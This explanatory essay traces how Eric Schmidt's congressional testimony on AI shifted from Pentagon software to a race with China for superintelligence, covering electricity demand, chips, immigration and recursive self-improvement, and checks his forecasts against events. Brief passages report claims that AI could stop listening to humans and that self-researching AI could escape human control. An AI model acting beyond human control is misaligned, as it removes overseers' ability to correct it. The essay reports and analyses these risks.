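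Two Democrats questioned the plan on other grounds. Scott Peters asked whether the industry's demand had to be taken as given, or whether phones could do some of the computing. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez argued that households would pay for the new infrastructure through their bills, and that much of the new power would come from fossil fuels. Schmidt replied that more supply and competition would help with bills, and that AI would later discover cleaner sources of energy. That may happen, but he didn't estimate how much it would reduce emissions or when, and new gas plants would add to emissions immediately.

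Congress rejected much of Turk's advice. The July 2025 law that raised the tax credit for chip plants also ended the clean-power credits early for most new wind and solar projects, though it kept them for batteries and nuclear power. Developers kept building, and in early 2026 the government expected solar, wind and batteries to make up more than 90% of the year's new capacity.

### Did demand grow as he said?

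Forecasters had disagreed about this for some time. At a 2024 hearing of the same committee's energy panel, estimates of annual growth in electricity demand ranged from 5% to 20%, according to Latitude Media's *Bad data means bad predictions, experts advise Congress on AI load growth*. Forecasting is difficult partly because developers often approach several utilities about a single project, and each utility may count it.

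At the 2025 hearing, Turk and Micron's executive used a forecast from the consulting firm Grid Strategies that total US electricity demand would grow by 128 gigawatts over five years. In November 2025 the firm raised its forecast to 166 gigawatts, but warned that utilities were probably overstating demand from data centers. The utilities expected about 90 gigawatts from data centers by 2030, similar to Schmidt's figure, while market analysts' forecasts pointed to about 65.

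No federal agency regularly publishes a national, metered count of data centers' electricity use, so even the figures for 2026 are estimates. In October 2025, S&P Global's 451 Research expected data centers to draw about 76 gigawatts from the grid in 2026, up from 62 the year before, and 134 by 2030. At that pace, demand would grow by Schmidt's first 29 gigawatts by 2027, as he predicted. But BloombergNEF, another research firm, expected only 106 gigawatts by 2035. Schmidt's figure for 2027 looks reasonable, while his figure for 2030 is near the top of the range of forecasts.

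No 10-gigawatt data center was running in 2026. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, expected the first one-gigawatt sites to open that year. Meta says its site in Louisiana could grow to five gigawatts, and Fermi America has proposed an 11-gigawatt site in Texas. These plans support what Schmidt said about companies' intentions, but many announced projects never reach full size.

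His broader claim, that a lack of electricity would limit the industry, held up well. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips it could not plug in. A month later PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, failed to secure enough generating capacity to meet its reliability target for 2027–28, largely because of demand from data centers.

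### China has more power but fewer chips

Schmidt was right when he told the committee that China did "not have the power problem that we see". China added roughly 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about ten times as much as the United States, and it already produced more than twice as much electricity. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than nuclear plants of the same size, and China's factories and cities need a lot of the electricity. Even so, China can power new data centers far more easily than the United States can.

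China's advantage in electricity has not so far given it more computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. China could not buy or make enough advanced chips to use its advantage. If SMIC learns to make them in large numbers, or the US government lets Nvidia sell them freely to China, electricity could matter as much as Schmidt said it would.

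## How did his case change from Pentagon software to a race for superintelligence?

In 2018 Schmidt told Congress that the Pentagon was bad at adopting software. Seven years later he told Congress that the United States had to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, before China did. The stakes he described had grown enormously, but his requests had changed much less.

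### From "too simplistic" to "we must win"

In January 2020 Schmidt told the House Science Committee that it was "too simplistic" to call the contest with China an arms race. He thought it would be unwise to simply decouple the two countries' technology industries, and he wanted talks with China on AI safety. In the same statement, he forecast that China would overtake the United States. By February 2021 he was calling the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis", though he still allowed for some cooperation.

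When Schmidt testified in March 2023, ChatGPT had been out for a little over three months. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, he said he had worked in the field for 50 years and had "never seen something happen as fast as this round". About half of his written statement was a speech that ChatGPT had composed in his style, which he clearly labeled, and the statement didn't mention China. But in his spoken testimony, he called China "my primary focus" and said it would be "chilling" if the technology that taught and entertained people carried Chinese values. "This is a race, it's a competition," he told the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace.

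Schmidt dismissed the idea of dangerous machines that day. When Mace asked how to keep AI safe without stifling innovation, he complained that everyone pictured the Terminator films, and said the industry was "precisely not working on those things". Mace replied, "Not yet." Schmidt agreed, but thought it unlikely that the industry would. His proposals were about online platforms, which he said should trace the origin of content, know who their users were and publish how their algorithms worked.

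Two months later he told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that technology was "the defining competition of our time", with AI at its center. To show how seriously China took AI, he said he had watched a computer beat the top player of the board game Go in 2016, and that China cut off its television coverage as the human was losing. He seems to have merged two matches. Google's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016, but the match China kept off live broadcasts was against Ke Jie in Wuzhen a year later.

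At the end of 2023, Schmidt was more worried about powerful AI spreading to everyone. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum, he predicted that models would become 1,000 to 10,000 times more powerful over the next decade. That means doubling every nine to twelve months, though he didn't say how he measured power. Cheaper models, many of them free to download, were only 18 months to two years behind the best ones, and a skilled attacker could easily strip out their safeguards. He therefore wanted thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and wrote that if a model reached one, "then we should stop and consider how to handle this new capability".

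In 2023, Schmidt also thought governments were unlikely to agree on limits to robotic warfare but could probably agree to keep humans in meaningful control of it. That forecast has partly come true. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). However, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

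By April 2025 Schmidt's position was close to the arms-race view he had once found too simplistic. "We are in a race, and we must win," he wrote. At the hearing he said he was "much more concerned" about China reaching superintelligence first than about Taiwan, because that would change the balance of power in ways nobody could predict. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) quoted him as saying "We need to get there first", but the official transcript has the slightly milder "it is important that we get there first".

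Schmidt made one of his firmest predictions almost in passing at the same hearing. He asked Representative Gary Palmer whether he would act if told "with certainty" that in five years China could mount cyberattacks that American infrastructure had no defense against. Palmer said he would, and Schmidt replied, "I am telling you those now." Unlike most of his warnings, this one has a date, April 2030.

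Schmidt was less clear about what winning meant. Representative Cliff Bentz, who had been reading about the Manhattan Project, pointed out that its goal had been a bomb and asked what the goal was in AI. Schmidt answered that within five to ten years every American would have the equivalent of an Einstein in their pocket. "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?" he asked. His answer gave a vivid reason to care about the race but didn't define its goal.

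### What he kept asking for

Throughout this period, Schmidt wanted more public money for research. In late 2023 he repeated the AI Commission's request for $32 billion, which he said would match Cold War spending as a share of the economy. In 2025 he told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that what was being done to American research would harm the country "for the next 50 years". He objected in particular to a 15% cap on the overhead costs that federal research grants cover.

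He was just as consistent about skilled immigrants. In 2023 he asked for more visas for people with doctorates in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and computer science. He particularly wanted to keep researchers born in China, because the AI Commission had found that many of the top papers had Chinese-born authors. He said it made no sense to "educate them to the teeth and ship them back", and that China had gained its lead in quantum technology this way. If he meant Pan Jianwei, China's best-known quantum physicist, it is a poor example, because Pan earned his doctorate in Vienna.

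At the 2025 hearing, Representative Jake Auchincloss asked whether America could beat China in AI if the Trump administration kept up its posture toward immigrants, foreign students and universities. Schmidt said no. The administration went further that September, putting a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers. The United States was still ahead in December 2026, but the loss of researchers could take years to affect a country's best models.

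His complaint about government software hardly changed. In 2018 he told the Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon bought software as if it were hardware. In 2025 he made the same complaint about the whole federal government, saying it hired specific teams to deliver specific outcomes even though "software is never done". He also said many of its databases still ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

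### How AI would improve itself

In April 2025, Schmidt added superintelligence to his case, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He mentioned neither in his written statements of January 2020 and March 2023, his opening remarks at the two 2023 hearings or his Insight Forum statement. He came closest in March 2023, when he asked members to imagine living among "nonhuman intelligences" in 10, 20 or 30 years.

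Schmidt explained the mechanism, which he called "recursive self-learning", in his 2025 written statement. Earlier language models had learned mostly from text that people wrote. He expected AI to become able to train on data it had generated itself, first in mathematics and programming. A computer can check a proof or run a program immediately, without the real-world experiments that biology requires. An AI could therefore try many solutions, keep the ones that worked and learn from them, "all without human intervention". Combined with models that are good at ordinary language, such systems might then make discoveries in physics and economics.

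Schmidt wrote that these systems would rely "only on electricity to advance". This claim leaves out advanced chips, even though he had warned Congress that the United States relied on foreign factories for them.

At the hearing, Schmidt attributed most of his timelines to others. He said "some people" expected human-level AI within three to four years, or by April 2029. "We believe, as an industry," he said, that superintelligence could follow within a decade of the hearing. Speaking for himself, he said only that everyone present would live to see it. He was more specific about the first steps, predicting that AI programmers would replace traditional ones "very, very quickly" and that within a year the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students.

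Self-improvement matters to Schmidt's argument because it would make small leads valuable. He asked Representative Randy Weber to imagine that they were competitors and that Schmidt was six months ahead. Schmidt said Weber might think six months was nothing, but once progress became almost vertical, it would be "almost impossible for you to catch me up".

Suppose a single number could measure an AI's capability. If capability doubles every two years, a country with a six-month lead is 2^(6/24), or about 1.2 times, as capable as its rival. If it doubles every two months, the same lead makes the country 2^(6/2), or eight times, as capable. So Schmidt was right that a short lead matters more when progress is faster. But in both cases the rival reaches any given level six months later. The lead would become permanent only if the leader's AI sped up research more than the rival's AI did, or if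 the leader used its advantage to hold the rival back.

Copying makes a permanent lead harder to keep. At the same hearing, Schmidt said there was a lot of evidence that Chinese companies had used distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model questions and trains its own model on the answers. He admitted that the industry had not worked out how to stop it. If that remains true, the country that is behind will keep improving by training on the leader's models.

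### What had happened by late 2026

Schmidt was right about mathematics, and if anything too cautious, because AI went well past the level of a graduate student. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. That month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast computers can multiply very large grids of numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the central result was formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs. This is very close to the self-contained checking Schmidt had described.

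His forecasts about programmers were less accurate. Outside Congress, he said AI would probably replace "the vast majority of programmers" within a year, according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs, but companies still employed large numbers of programmers, many of whom now directed and checked the AI's work.

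He also made AI self-improvement sound more advanced than he had told Congress it was. City AM quoted him as saying that computers "are now doing self-improvement" and "don't have to listen to us anymore". His examples included AI that tested its own hypotheses in robotic laboratories, although he had told the committee that fields needing real experiments would be harder to automate.

The best public evidence on self-improvement came in November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models predicted company code they had not seen before. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, as soon as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the research group METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the models' prediction error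 had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

This is what one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, and AI was doing a growing share of the labs' research by then. But the figures come from one company and one kind of text, and they can't separate the AI's contribution from that of more computing power, better data or clever people. Researchers were also still choosing the goals and running the projects. Schmidt's prediction that AI would improve itself with no human involvement had not come true, though it looked far more plausible than when he made it.

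### What he wrote outside Congress

A month before the 2025 hearing, Schmidt published a paper that seemed to argue against racing to superintelligence. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A congressional commission had proposed a national program to reach superintelligence before America's rivals, modeled on the project that built the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned against such a program, as Semafor reported in *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

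Schmidt and his two co-authors argued that China would sabotage any American project to build AI that could dominate it, using cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, and that the United States would do the same to China. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and wanted governments to make it stable. They also wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen America's economy and military. They were especially worried about AI that does its own research, because people could lose control of it. In his written testimony a month later, Schmidt called the point at which AI could train itself "the real magic".

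In August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu, a researcher in his office, wrote an essay for *The New York Times* titled *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America*. They argued that American companies were fixated on human-level AI, whose arrival was uncertain, while China concentrated on using the AI that already existed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Schmidt said Europe would end up using Chinese models unless it spent heavily on its own.

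These positions are arguably consistent. Schmidt asked Congress for electricity, immigrants and light regulation so that private companies could stay ahead, but never for a Manhattan Project. Competitiveness was also one of the three parts of the strategy paper. He wrote in his testimony that dialogue with China "remains crucial" because both countries faced risks such as AI-enabled bioterrorism. The essay is compatible with this too, since a country can try to build the best AI and still want its farmers and factories to use what already exists.

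But the paper's central claim is that trying to reach superintelligence first is dangerous because it invites an attack. Schmidt told Congress that it was "crucial that America get there first", and neither his opening remarks nor his written statement mentioned sabotage or mutual deterrence. He said that a Chinese superintelligence would upset the balance of power, but didn't add that China would see an American one the same way. Wang, his coauthor, testified on the same panel that the United States had to "dominate".

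The essay is also hard to reconcile with the testimony. He and Xu wrote that China was far less interested than Silicon Valley in building AI that surpasses humans, which would make it a strange opponent in a race for superintelligence. Schmidt may have changed his mind in the four months between the two, but he didn't say so. His descriptions of the danger conflict, even though his policies are mostly consistent, and the description he gave Congress was the one most likely to encourage a race.

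### Why did his case change?

The release of ChatGPT accounts for Schmidt's change of tone in March 2023, but it can't explain why he began discussing superintelligence two years later. A more likely cause is the step-by-step reasoning models that companies began releasing in late 2024, which learn by trial and error. Schmidt told Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in 2025 that such systems "discover new things", and his account of self-improvement requires this kind of AI.

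Chinese progress made the contest seem closer. Schmidt told the 2025 hearing that nobody had expected DeepSeek and that its models now matched some of the best. "China has arrived into the competition," he said. This helps to explain his urgency, but he had already called the competition the defining one in May 2023, when he thought the United States was ahead.

The committees also wanted different things from him. The Armed Services Committee asked about Pentagon procurement in 2018, while the Select Committee existed to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His 2023 testimony suggests that the committees' interests influenced what he said, since he wrote a statement on generative AI without mentioning China and then made China his whole theme two months later. But other things influenced him too, because he brought up China in March without being asked. An energy committee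 could also have discussed power plants without hearing about superintelligence, though the prospect of it gave members a much stronger reason to build them.

I think Schmidt's fears changed mostly because the technology changed, and that what he chose to stress depended a good deal on his audience.

### Does talk of a race make things worse?

Before Schmidt's 2018 hearing, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making countries less willing to cooperate. They also argued that if such talk did start a race, developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first and that American companies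 used the supposed race to resist regulation.

Schmidt could reply that the competition exists whatever anyone calls it. China set its 2030 goal before he began warning Congress about AI, and its companies would not stop building models if American witnesses used milder language. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company is pursuing human-level AI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described a path to superintelligence. Schmidt could add that a government that doesn't know it is in a competition will prepare badly for it.

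This is a good answer to the claim that the race is pure invention, but a weaker one to the claim that the language changes what governments do, because the 2025 hearing gives an example. Guthrie, the committee's chairman, said Schmidt's talk and book had given him "a sense of mission", which he summed up as who would win "the war for AI". Bentz then said the issue was so important that "we need to waive environmental rules", and asked the witnesses for their best arguments to persuade the public.

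Schmidt wanted the government to know what AI companies were doing, but he preferred a "light touch" and said the companies were already working hard to keep their models safe. He also recommended a classified version of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to study what China was building. David Turk, the former deputy energy secretary, agreed with him at the same hearing that the United States was in a race it must not lose. But Turk wanted stricter oversight, with a law requiring experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to test new models before their release.
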